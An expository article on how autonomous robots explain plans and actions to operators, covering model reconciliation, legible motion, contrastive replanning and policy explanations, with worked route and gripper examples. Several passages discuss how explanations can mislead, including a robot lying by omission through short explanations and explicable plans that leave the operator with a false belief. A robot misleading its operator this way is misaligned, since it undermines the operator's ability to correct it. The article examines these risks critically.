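# How autonomous robots explain their actions to operators before and after acting

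## What robots explain, to whom, and at which moments

Autonomous robots sense their surroundings and choose at least some of their own movements. A person sets the goal, and software works out how to reach it. Robot explanation is the area of robotics concerned with giving people the reasons for those choices. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) defines explainability as a robot's ability to provide information about its inner workings that lets an observer infer how or why it behaves as it does. An operator is an observer who directs or supervises the robot and can approve, stop or correct it. Before acting, a robot can give the operator a justification, which is its reasons for choosing an action based on the information available at the time. After acting, it can give a post-hoc account, which explains what happened and why.

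For most of the history of industrial robotics, hardly anyone needed robots to explain their actions, either before or after acting. A welding arm repeats a path that a programmer wrote, and the reason for each movement is in the program. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reported in July that most robots still work like this or under remote human control. By November, Google DeepMind had robots choosing their own movements on working car production lines. The company ran its new model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced on 10 November, on humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots took loose parts out of bulk containers and laid them in trays in the exact order that each vehicle on the line needs, a job called kitting. *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (Infobae,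 2026) reports that they succeeded 96% of the time and corrected deviations without human help. The trials are still a pilot project, according to *Már a kecskeméti Mercedes-gyárban is munkába álltak az ember alakú robotok* (Világgazdaság, 2026). When the robots fail, as they do in 4% of attempts, programmers cannot trace the movement to a line of code, because nobody programmed that movement.

### One command, from camera to contact

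Suppose an operator tells a kitting robot to put a metal bracket in the third slot of a tray. Cameras supply images and distances, and sensors supply the arm's joint angles. Software combines these readings into a world model, a running estimate of which objects are present, where they are and where the robot's own limbs are. Every later stage uses that estimate, so if it places the bracket two centimetres too far to the left, the hand will go too far left by the same distance.

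A task planner then works out a sequence of actions. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han and Norton, 2019) splits a pick-up task into locating the object, navigating to it and grasping it, and splits the grasp into reaching, grabbing and drawing the arm back. For each reach, a motion planner looks for a path that brings the hand to the bracket without hitting the bin. This involves inverse kinematics, which means calculating the joint angles that would put the hand at a chosen position. A controller turns the path into motor commands, comparing measured with intended positions many times a second and correcting the difference. Finally, the fingers touch the bracket, and whether it lifts with them depends on friction and its weight.

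A fault at any stage shows up as a failure at another. In Han and Norton's example, the motion planner finds no valid joint angles, so the reach fails, which makes the grab and then the grasp fail. Reporting only the failed grasp would be accurate but would give the operator little to act on. Han and Norton want the system to choose which level of the failure to report to each listener. An expert operator would read that no valid inverse kinematics solution exists, while a bystander would hear "I could not reach the object."

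### What physical action changes

The timing of a robot's explanation matters a good deal because some physical mistakes can't be undone, whereas a chatbot's bad answer can usually be deleted. An operator can still refuse a plan to drill if the robot explains it beforehand, but even an excellent explanation afterward can't undo a misplaced hole, a crushed part or an injured hand.

Robots also act on quantities that they can only estimate. A gripper with two fingers, each pressing on the bracket with force N, holds it while 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and metal, m is the bracket's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A half-kilogram bracket weighs about 4.9 newtons. If the robot estimates μ at 0.4, it calculates that 8 newtons per finger can support 6.4 newtons, which leaves a margin. If a film of oil halves μ, the grip can support only 3.2 newtons,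 and the bracket falls. The robot's reason for pressing with 8 newtons was sound, but it relied on a friction estimate that was wrong for this bracket. An honest justification would have included that estimate along with the chosen force.

The time available also limits when a robot can explain itself. Even a slow arm, moving at a quarter of a metre per second, travels more than a metre in the five seconds a person needs to read a couple of sentences, so either the robot waits for the operator or the explanation describes a situation that has already passed. Sakai and Nagai (2021) observe in *Explainable Autonomous Robots* that a team of people and robots in disaster response may have no time for explanations at all, whereas a household robot usually has plenty. Computing adds further delay. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so commands reach the robot with some lag, according to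 UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the reasoning itself has to keep pace with events in the physical world.

### Four kinds of decision software

How much a robot can explain depends heavily on the software that selects its actions. A planner starts with a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of available actions, each with preconditions that must be true beforehand and effects that follow. It then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Software can trace the purpose of each step in that sequence. For example, the robot moves the lid because the bin must be open before it can grasp the bracket. Some planners work with probabilities instead of certainties. Han and Norton describe a method by Wang, Pynadath and Hill that uses information from such a planner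 to fill in sentence templates, giving the relative likelihood of different outcomes and the expected accuracy of the robot's sensors.

A behaviour tree is a branching program that checks conditions to select the robot's next action. One common type of branch runs its steps in sequence and stops when one fails; another tries alternatives until one succeeds. Since engineers write the branches by hand, the robot can name the condition that made it take a particular branch ("the gripper is empty, so I am going back to the bin"). It cannot explain why the engineers chose that order of branches unless they wrote the reason into the tree.

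The explanations given by belief-desire-intention agents come closest to the way people talk about one another. Such an agent stores explicit beliefs and goals and commits to plans from a written library, where each plan lists the beliefs under which it applies. An explanation can cite the belief ("the tray is empty") or the goal ("the line needs a full tray"). Han and Norton report that when Kaptein and colleagues compared the two forms, using a tree of goals and sub-goals joined by beliefs, adults significantly preferred explanations that cited goals. But preference is weak evidence of usefulness, and an operator checking for a mistaken belief might well need an explanation that cites beliefs.

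A vision-language-action model, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Nobody wrote rules for such a model, and it need not contain any statement like "grasp requires an open bin". In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) argue that the reasons behind a black-box model's behaviour are not accessible, and that deep learning alone cannot solve this problem. Some vision-language-action models write text, called a reasoning trace, before they produce a movement. The trace reads like a justification, but researchers have to test its faithfulness, which is how closely a stated reason reflects the process that produced the action.

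Real robots mix these kinds. In the Mercedes-Benz trials, one model analysed instructions and video and followed the workflow, while another controlled the arms and hands. The planning model may therefore be able to explain why the robot picked up a certain bracket, but it can only interpret the other network's behaviour when an operator asks why the fingers closed where they did.

### Who is asking

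Operators want to know whether to approve, stop or correct the robot's action. Bystanders, who share the space but have no control over the robot, mostly need to know what it is about to do and whether they should move. Developers want enough detail about a fault to repair it. Investigators, who arrive after an accident and sometimes have legal powers, need an account they can check against evidence.

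Han and Norton cite findings that traceability and verification matter greatly to engineers, while laypeople want explanations they can understand. Han and Norton propose linked explanations at several levels, so that a person who finds the short answer inadequate can ask for a more detailed one. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 62 papers on robots and software agents that explain their behaviour, and found that few systems adapted to their audience. Many of the papers were purely conceptual, lacked an evaluation or used simple scenarios.

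An explanation simplified for a lay audience may no longer reflect how the robot made its decision. Ehsan and colleagues, whose work Han and Norton summarise, distinguish an explanation, which can expose a system's inner workings, from a rationale, which justifies an action in terms a non-developer would use without trying to reveal the algorithm. A rationale may be all that a passer-by wants. But for an operator deciding whether to let a half-tonne machine proceed, a plausible story unconnected to the decision process could be worse than no explanation. Sakai and Nagai note that people tend to believe that a robot will not lie and that its knowledge is always correct. They see this belief as helping explanations succeed, but it would help a false explanation just as much.

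Infobae reports that researchers already use Gemini 4 Argon, a general model from Google, to help identify from video why a robot's task failed. This explanation comes after the fact and from outside the robot. The video can show a bracket slipping, but not the friction estimate the robot used for its grip.

### The questions, before, during and after

Sakai and Nagai illustrate the basic questions with a household robot. Its user asks for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. If the user asks "What are you doing?", the robot can say it is fetching a drink from the pantry. Drinks in the pantry are warm, so the user might then ask "How will this be achieved?", and the robot can reply that it will add ice. "Why?" has two good answers, a cause (the user's younger brother drank the cold one this morning) and a purpose (the user will have a cold drink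 to take out later). The philosopher Daniel Dennett separated these two senses of "why" as "how come?" and "what for?".

People who supervise industrial robots ask sharper versions. The table applies four of them to the bracket.

| Question | When it usually arises | A possible answer | What the answer draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | Before or during | "The next car needs this bracket first." | The goal and the plan |
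| Why not that? | Before or during, sometimes after | "The nearer bracket lies under two others." | A comparison with the rejected option |
| Why can't you? | Before, or when the robot stops | "No position of my arm reaches that corner of the bin." | The limit that rules out every plan |
| What happened? | After | "The bracket slipped as I lifted it." | Records of the action and its outcome |

"Why not that?" is a contrastive question, short for "why this rather than that?", and the "that" is called the foil. To answer "Why can't you?", the robot must identify what is preventing the action, since it has no plan to justify. The operator may be able to fix the problem, for instance by turning the bin round. An answer given during the action must be short enough for the operator to use before the next movement, and the robot may have changed its plan since the operator last looked.

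Marfil and colleagues arrange such questions on Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", which has three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns association, written P(y | x), such as how likely a slip is given that the metal looks shiny. Doing concerns intervention, written P(y | do(x), z), where "do" means that the robot sets x itself instead of observing it. An example is how likely a slip is if the robot presses with 12 newtons, given its subsequent sensor readings. Imagining concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened had something been different. This is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that outcome y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. For example, if the robot pressed with 8 newtons and the bracket fell, would it have fallen at 12?

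In this scheme, "Why am I going to do it?" sits on the middle rung and "Why did I do this instead of that?" on the top one, largely because of timing. Before the robot acts, both options are still open, so comparing them requires only a prediction for each. After it acts, it has carried out one option, and the other has to be reconstructed with every relevant circumstance held as it was. Finding a root cause takes the same reasoning, since a root cause is the fault or condition whose removal would have prevented the unexpected outcome. For the fallen bracket, the film of oil is an obvious candidate.

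### From expert systems to explainable robots

The idea that a machine should explain its conclusions dates from about the 1970s, when researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. Wallkötter and colleagues describe one of them, MYCIN, which gave advice on infectious diseases and let doctors ask about a particular decision. The rules that produced the advice also served as the explanation, whereas the neural networks used since then have no such rules to show.

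Interest in explanations from robots came later. In 2017 Pat Langley and colleagues wrote of "explainable agency", which a review by Anjomshoae and colleagues describes as autonomous agents explaining their actions and the reasons leading to their decisions. The number of papers in the review rose from two in 2009 to 18 in 2018. Anjomshoae and colleagues begin their case for the subject by arguing that people treat robots as having mental states and make up an explanation when they aren't given one. That explanation may be wrong, and in some situations believing it puts the person in danger.

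Roboticists have largely turned to the social sciences to work out what makes a good explanation. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, surveyed work in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. In the summary by Wallkötter and colleagues, he described explanation as contrastive, selected and social: people ask why one thing happened rather than another, want a few of the many contributing causes, and expect the answer to suit the person who asked. Miller added that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person. Because this evidence is about people explaining things to people, applying it to robots is an assumption. It is a reasonable one given the psychologist Bertram Malle's argument that people expect robots' explanations to use the same concepts as explanations of human behaviour.

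Robots also need to be selective for a practical reason. Sakai and Nagai point out that a robot that explained every action would give far more detail than a user could absorb, and would not seem more reliable. To choose what to leave out, the robot needs some estimate of what the listener already believes. The robot's model is what the robot takes to be true of its task, abilities and surroundings, and the operator's model is what the operator believes about the same things. The two models can differ, as when the user who expected the robot at the refrigerator did not know that the cold drink was gone. A robot can sometimes avoid the question "why?" by following the plan its operator expects. Sakai and Nagai doubt that this can always work, because human and robot bodies differ so much that the two naturally plan from different models. Chakraborti and colleagues coined the term "model reconciliation"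 for explaining a plan by telling the operator those differences between the two models that make the plan look wrong.

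## Explaining a plan by correcting what the operator believes

An operator who objects to a robot's plan may be reasoning well from different beliefs. If a robot heads for a door that its operator believes is locked, showing how the planner searched won't help much, because the operator rejects one of the facts the search began with. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) called an explanation that stays inside the robot's model a soliloquy. Their alternative, model reconciliation, corrects the operator's model with as few changes as possible. Marfil and colleagues still described it this way in October 2026.

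### When a plan counts as explained

Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the operator's model. Each contains the starting situation, the goal, and the cost, preconditions and effects of every action. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan doesn't reach the goal in that model. C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that works in M. The operator has reason to object when

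C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H).

The plan π is optimal in the robot's model, M_R, but not in the operator's model, M_H. An explanation E is a set of corrections to M_H, all of which must agree with M_R. It is complete when C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E), meaning that an operator who accepts the corrections can find no better plan.

Suppose a robot has to carry a part across a building by one of three routes.

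| Route | Cost | Robot's model | Operator's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a corridor | 5 | Blocked | Open |
| B, through a door | 9 | Open | Locked |
| C, the long way round | 12 | Open | Open |

The two models also differ on whether the storeroom light is on and where the charging dock is, but neither difference affects the journey. The robot chooses B, its best open route, while the operator expects A and thinks B is impossible.

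| What the robot tells the operator | Route the operator then prefers | How much worse B looks than that route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, at 5 | Infinitely |
| "The door on B is open" | A, at 5 | By 4 |
| "Corridor A is blocked" | C, at 12 | Infinitely |
| Both facts | B, at 9 | Not at all |

The operator needs both facts. An operator who learns only about the door sees that B is possible but still thinks A is better. One who learns only about the corridor rules out A but still thinks B is locked, so C looks like the only way through. Chakraborti and colleagues' basic definition accepts any correction that narrows the gap in the last column, so the fact about the door is a partial explanation by itself. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) uses the same measure and treats the robot's plan as optimal from the operator's point of view once the gap reaches zero.

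Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish several kinds of explanation by how much the robot reveals. A model patch lists every difference between the two models. In this example there are four, two of them useless. A model patch is complete and easy to compute but can be very long. A plan patch lists only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. For route B that is the open door, so the operator learns that the plan can work but not that it is the best one. A minimal complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal, which here is the two facts in the last row.

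A minimal monotonic explanation is the smallest set of corrections that keeps the plan optimal whatever else the operator later learns about the robot's model. In the route example this is the same pair, since the light and the dock never matter. The two kinds of explanation differ in Chakraborti and colleagues' example of the Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck, drive and put the block down. An operator who knows neither requirement sees the tuck as a wasted step until told that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the operator later finds out that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan seems to fail, because it has no separate step for lowering the torso and the operator doesn't know that tucking the arm does this too. A monotonic explanation says from the start that driving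 requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The extra length is worthwhile when an operator and a robot work together for weeks, because one short explanation can undermine another.

The number of facts in an explanation is still a crude measure of how good it is. Several explanations can tie for the shortest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

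### Searching through possible beliefs

To find a minimal complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues' software searches through possible versions of the operator's model instead of sequences of actions. It starts from M_H and applies one correction at a time. For each version, it solves the planning problem again to check whether the robot's plan is now optimal. Because it tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, the first set that works is the smallest.

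With four differences there are 2⁴ = 16 versions of the operator's model. A plain search of the route example might check 11 of them: one with no corrections, four with one and six with two. The researchers shorten the search by favouring corrections that affect either the robot's plan or the plan the operator currently expects. In the example, this postpones the corrections about the light and the dock, and the search needs only four checks. The search for a monotonic explanation starts from M_R instead. It adds the operator's mistaken beliefs back into that model and looks for the largest set that could stay uncorrected without ever making the robot's plan look like the wrong choice. The robot's explanation has to correct the rest.

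Each check is itself a planning problem, so the time needed rises steeply with the number of differences between the models. In the 2017 tests, one block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 with five, 600 with seven and 6,850 (nearly two hours) with ten. Faster computers help, but each added difference doubles the number of versions.

The researchers also tried a quicker, approximate test. The plan must work in the corrected model, and every step must contribute something. The corrections must also either lower the plan's cost in the operator's model or make the operator's preferred plan fail. In the route example, once the robot says that the door is open, B works and its cost falls from infinity to 9. The robot could stop there under this test, even though the operator would still prefer A.

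### Two studies with a simulated rescue robot

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method with human participants in a 2018 study, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. The study was set in a damaged building where rubble had closed some passages and collapsed walls had opened others. The robot inside had an up-to-date map, but its commander outside had the old one.

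In the first study, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve participants only had to make sure that the teammate would see the plan as correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimal complete explanations. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues' later version of *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* counts the first group's behavior as a failure for the hypothesis that people leave out irrelevant detail of their own accord. That group may have marked everything because the maps were small and nobody was in a hurry. The researchers had told everyone to annotate the map, so the study can't show that people would choose this form of explanation unprompted. Many participants also wrote extra comments, some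 of which compared the plan's cost with that of alternatives.

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation mostly judged correctly. They could also generally tell when a plan patch showed that a plan would work but not that it was optimal. Most said their trust in the robot had grown.

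These results are encouraging about comprehension but provide little evidence about safety. The researchers warned participants of a 400-point penalty for approving a plan that could not work, but every plan in the study could work. The study therefore could not show whether explanations help operators catch a bad plan or make them more likely to approve one. It also had no comparison group that judged the same plans without explanations.

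### Doing what the operator expects

Researchers call a plan explicable when it matches what the operator already expects. The plan has to work in the robot's own model, M_R, but it need not be the lowest-cost plan there. Its cost in the operator's model of the robot, M_H, should be close to C*(M_H), the lowest cost of any plan for the task in that model. The 2018 data show the average cost to the robot of choosing explicable plans.

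| Plan the robot follows | Facts in the explanation | Cost of the plan to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | None | 16 |

Avoiding explanation altogether nearly tripled the plan's cost, though the increase depends on the maps the researchers drew and could differ on others. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their own map.

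Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, had the planner weigh the two costs while it was still choosing a plan. It minimises

|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)),

where |E| is the number of facts in the explanation. The designer sets α, which is how many facts the robot should be willing to explain to save one unit of cost. In the route example, B needs two facts and wastes nothing, so it scores 2. Route C needs only one, that corridor A is blocked, but costs 3 more than B, so it scores 1 + 3α. The robot should take C only if α is below one third.

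Route A scores nothing because the robot can't use it, so even the most expected plan that works requires some explanation. The same thing happened when the researchers demonstrated the method on a Fetch robot in a rescue scenario. To take the more expected route, the robot had to explain one fact and clear away rubble. Its most efficient route avoided the rubble but required explaining three facts.

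An explicable plan can leave the operator with a false belief, and the formula doesn't include this disadvantage. An operator who watches the robot take the long way round still thinks the door on B is locked, which could matter a good deal in a fire.

### Moving so that the goal is readable

Even an operator who knows the building may not know which of several objects a robot arm is reaching for, but the arm's movement can show this. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the goal. It is legible if observers who don't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the early part of the movement.

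Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer's guess with Bayes' rule:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G),

where G is a possible goal. They assume that people expect efficient movement, so the probability of a path falls exponentially as its cost rises. Suppose a robot hand is reaching for the right-hand one of two brackets, both equally far from its starting point and equally likely as targets. Let each centimetre of travel cost 0.25, and count only the shortest way to finish each reach. If the hand goes straight for its target, it might at some point be 20 centimetres from the right bracket and 24 from the left. The odds on the right bracket are then e^(0.25 × 4), about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. If the hand swings outward first, so that the distances are 20 and 28 centimetres, the odds rise to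 e², about 7.4 to 1, or 88%.

The outward swing makes the motion more legible but less predictable, since anyone who already knew the target would expect a straight reach. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that novice users read the robot's goal better as the exaggeration grew, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the motion confused them and they became significantly less confident about what the robot intended.

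*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites later work in which legible motion conveyed intent better and made people feel safer. It adds that researchers have barely explored how such motion affects the quality of people's corrections, on which an operator's supervision depends. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) lists gaze, lights, screens and augmented-reality overlays alongside motion as ways a robot can convey intent.

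All of these signals can show what the robot is about to do without explaining why. If the operator thinks the door on B is locked, a robot that turns conspicuously towards B only reveals the disagreement sooner, which is still useful because it gives the operator more time to stop the robot.

### When the robot doesn't know what the operator believes

A robot moving its arm can reasonably assume that people expect a nearly straight path. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, point out that task plans have no such default. The 2017 method nevertheless assumes that the robot has the operator's complete model, written in the same planning language as its own. This assumption is defensible in search and rescue, where everyone starts from the same blueprint, but hard to believe in most other workplaces.

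Sreedharan and colleagues respond by letting the robot be uncertain about what the operator believes. If it is unsure about k of the operator's beliefs, there are 2^k models the operator might have. A conformant explanation makes the plan optimal in every one of them. The robot can check this with only two models, the most permissive, in which every uncertain belief makes the task easier, and the strictest, in which every one makes it harder. If the plan is optimal in the permissive model and works in the strict one, it must be optimal in all the others, because none of them can contain a better plan than the permissive model does.

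They also define an explanation's robustness as the total probability of the models in which it succeeds. Suppose the robot is 70% sure that the operator already knows corridor A is blocked. Saying only that the door on B is open then has a robustness of 0.7, while stating both facts has a robustness of 1. The longer explanation may tell operators something they already know, which is annoying and can reduce their trust in the robot. With a conditional explanation, the robot avoids this by first asking "Do you know that corridor A is blocked?" and continuing only if the answer is no. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that a robot could be lying by omission if it keeps its explanations short by relying on what people don't know.

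*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to predict where the user's model differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's object database and world model. The method does not require an explicit version of the user's model, M_H, on the grounds that supplying one is too cumbersome for people. This makes it far easier to use, and it can explain disagreements about the state of the room as well as the choice of a plan. However, it loses the formal guarantee of completeness, which can't be checked without representing M_H.

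### When the operator is not a perfect planner

The definition of a complete explanation also assumes that operators, given the right facts, will work out the best plan for themselves. The second study gave reason to doubt this. According to the later version of the paper, participants did not ask for an explanation in around 40% of the cases where the plan was suboptimal on their map and, under the theory, they should have asked. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this mostly to the limits of human inference. An operator can easily compare three routes, but with thirty they could accept every correction and still not see why B is best.

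Sreedharan and colleagues suggest breaking the problem into smaller parts, or showing a specific alternative plan and its higher cost. They admit that an accurate model of how people plan with limited reasoning power is still far off. Chakraborti and colleagues had proposed in 2017 that the robot allow for operators who settle for a nearly optimal plan. Either change would make the method more realistic but would leave a less definite test for when the robot has explained enough.

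Requiring optimal plans also causes problems for the robot. A robot that moves and applies force is a hybrid system, in which discrete choices interact with continuous quantities. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans. This doubt seems justified for physical robots. A weaker standard would often serve the operator just as well, such as showing that the plan is better than the alternative the operator has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) develops this approach.

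### When the robot is the one that is wrong

Every correction must agree with the robot's model, M_R, but the definition doesn't require M_R to match the actual building. Suppose the robot has misclassified a plastic strip curtain in corridor A as a wall in its camera images. It tells the operator that A is blocked and the door on B is open, and the operator approves route B. This explanation is complete under the formal definition, even though it has replaced the operator's correct belief that A is passable with a false one.

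The 2017 paper discusses this only briefly, without working out the details. Chakraborti and colleagues say that the operator could instead respond by correcting the robot's model, and that when nobody knows the truth, the robot may need to consider several possible models and refine them through dialogue. The 2018 studies don't cover this case, because the robot's map was always right in them.

Still, the method identifies the disputed facts that the choice of plan depends on. An operator can check the claim "Corridor A is blocked" on a camera feed, or reject it if they walked down that corridor ten minutes ago. This works better if the robot presents the fact as a disagreement to settle and says which sensor detected the obstruction and when. The operator can't catch a mistake this way if they share it with the robot. If both wrongly believe that the floor beyond the door can bear the robot's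 weight, the explanation won't mention the floor, because it covers only the differences between their models.

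## Answering why the robot chose one plan, movement or force over another

An operator who objects to a plan often has another one in mind. In model reconciliation, the robot has to work out which of the operator's beliefs make its plan look wrong. If the operator instead asks a contrastive question, such as "Why go the long way round instead of through the door?", the robot knows which alternative, or foil, they have in mind. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the robot can then leave out corrections that matter only to plans the operator never considered, although each answer may prompt the operator to raise another foil. One way to answer is to plan again with the operator's suggestion as an extra requirement and compare the result with the original plan.

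### Planning again with the operator's suggestion

Benjamin Krarup and colleagues set out this procedure for task plans in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. Software turns the operator's question into a constraint and adds it to the robot's planning model. Any plan for this restricted model is also a plan for the original model, and it satisfies the constraint. The planner that produced the original plan solves the restricted model, a separate program checks the new plan against the original model, and an interface shows the two plans side by side. The robot and the operator must share a vocabulary of actions and objects, but the robot doesn't need a model of the operator's beliefs.

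In the running example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move one pallet to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. The planner gives both pallets to Jerry. Since Tom visits shelf 6 early on, an operator might ask why Tom doesn't load the pallet there. The software adds a fact to the model, "Tom has loaded this pallet", which only that action can make true, and makes it part of the goal, so the planner has to include the action.

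| | Planner's choice | Operator's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that moves the second pallet | Jerry | Tom |
| Jerry reaches shelf 6 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| Both pallets in place | 20.0 | 23.5 |

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) defines the comparison as four items: the actions that stay, those that are removed, those that are added, and the difference in cost. Here the operator's suggestion takes 3.5 units of time longer because only one robot fits at a shelf, so Jerry has to wait at shelf 5 for 11 units until Tom has finished at shelf 6. The comparison doesn't include this reason, and the operator has to work it out from the timings.

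The planner also interprets questions literally. If the operator asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the new plan adds a pointless stop there and takes 23.0 units. When Krarup and colleagues required the suggested action to contribute to the goal, the planner produced a plan lasting 29.0 units, in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again.

If the new plan is worse than the original, the differences help explain the planner's choice. If it is better, the robot should say so. When there are several objectives, such as time and energy, one plan may be better on some and worse on others. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) handles such comparisons by classifying competing plans as, for instance, the shortest or the safest, and building a narrative from their differences.

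When the planner finds no plan that includes the suggestion, Krarup and colleagues' software only reports the failure. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) instead uses simplified versions of the task to find reasons it has no solution. The system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses a language model to handle such questions in dialogue. It answers "Why is the task unsolvable?" with minimal sets of conflicting goals, and "How can I make the task solvable?" with minimal sets of goals to give up. For example, if a robot's battery lasts for any two of three deliveries but not all three, the three deliveries conflict, and the operator can make the task solvable by dropping any one.

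### Which questions people ask

To find out how common contrastive questions are, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, parcels travelling by truck and plane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, and 151 (89.9%) were contrastive. They most often asked why the plan included an action instead of leaving it out (75 questions). For two of the animations, the researchers told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, which probably raised the share of contrastive questions. But 65 of the 67 questions about the first animation, which came without that instruction, were also "why" questions.

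By contrast, a much larger study, *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who watched or read about household robots at work. The most common category, at 21.4% of the questions, was details of how the robot carried out its task. Participants gave "why" questions the second-lowest average importance of the 12 categories. They cared most about how the robot would handle difficult situations and how it made sure its actions were correct.

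The difference may come from what participants already knew. Krarup and colleagues described each planning problem in detail beforehand, so participants had little need to ask for basic facts, while Wachowiak and colleagues used video clips that averaged 35 seconds. This explanation fits experience in the drilling industry. When engineers began to automate drilling with planning software, users first asked general questions to check the planner's model, then asked about particular decisions once they trusted it. Contrastive answers may therefore be most useful to operators who know their robot well, though neither study recruited such people. Replanning can also answer some of the questions that Wachowiak and colleagues' participants ranked highest. For example, when an operator asks what the robot would do if a corridor were blocked, the software can change the starting situation instead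 of constraining the plan.

### From a difference to its cause

Krarup and colleagues also had 20 volunteers question the warehouse plan. Ten saw the two plans with their differences marked in colour, along with the costs, and ten saw only the plans. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. Some participants in the first group still wanted the logic behind a decision, and one expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". The study measured satisfaction, so it can't show whether the comparisons would help anyone catch a bad plan.

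In a later paper, *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues look for the reason one plan is better than another by removing details from the planning problem until the gap between the two plans is as small as possible. Suppose an operator asks why a delivery plan uses Truck 1 instead of Truck 2. Replanning with Truck 2 gives a longer route, but that doesn't explain why the route is longer. The software then deletes conditions from the model and plans again for both trucks. If the trucks do equally well without the weight limit on a bridge, that limit is a cause of the difference.

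In 2026 Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, defined how much of the gap a deletion explains as

1 − (gap after the deletion) / (gap before).

Suppose the plans take 40 minutes with Truck 1 and 60 with Truck 2, a gap of 20 minutes. If deleting the weight limit makes both take 40, the gap closes and the score is 1 − 0/20 = 1. If deleting the loading times shortens the plans to 35 and 55 minutes, the gap is still 20 and the score is 0. A good explanation also leaves the original plan's duration unchanged, as deleting the weight limit does here. The researchers asked 20 people to explain eight such differences in their own words and found that people reason this way, citing a feature of the problem whose removal would close the gap.

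### Explaining choices when outcomes are uncertain

A robot whose actions sometimes fail may need a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it could end up in, instead of a fixed plan. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, explain policies for Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. In their example, a robot on a grid moves as intended 90% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. At one junction it can go east or south. The expected distance to the destination is 5.555 squares from the square to the east, 9.999 from the one to the south and 6.666 from the junction itself, so the two choices compare as follows:

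East: 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 5.7

South: 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 9.7

The software can explain a move with a sentence such as "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." It can also give flexibility as the reason, since going east leaves four choices open at later junctions and going south leaves only two. To keep explanations short, it covers only critical states, where the best action is better than the worst by more than a set threshold.

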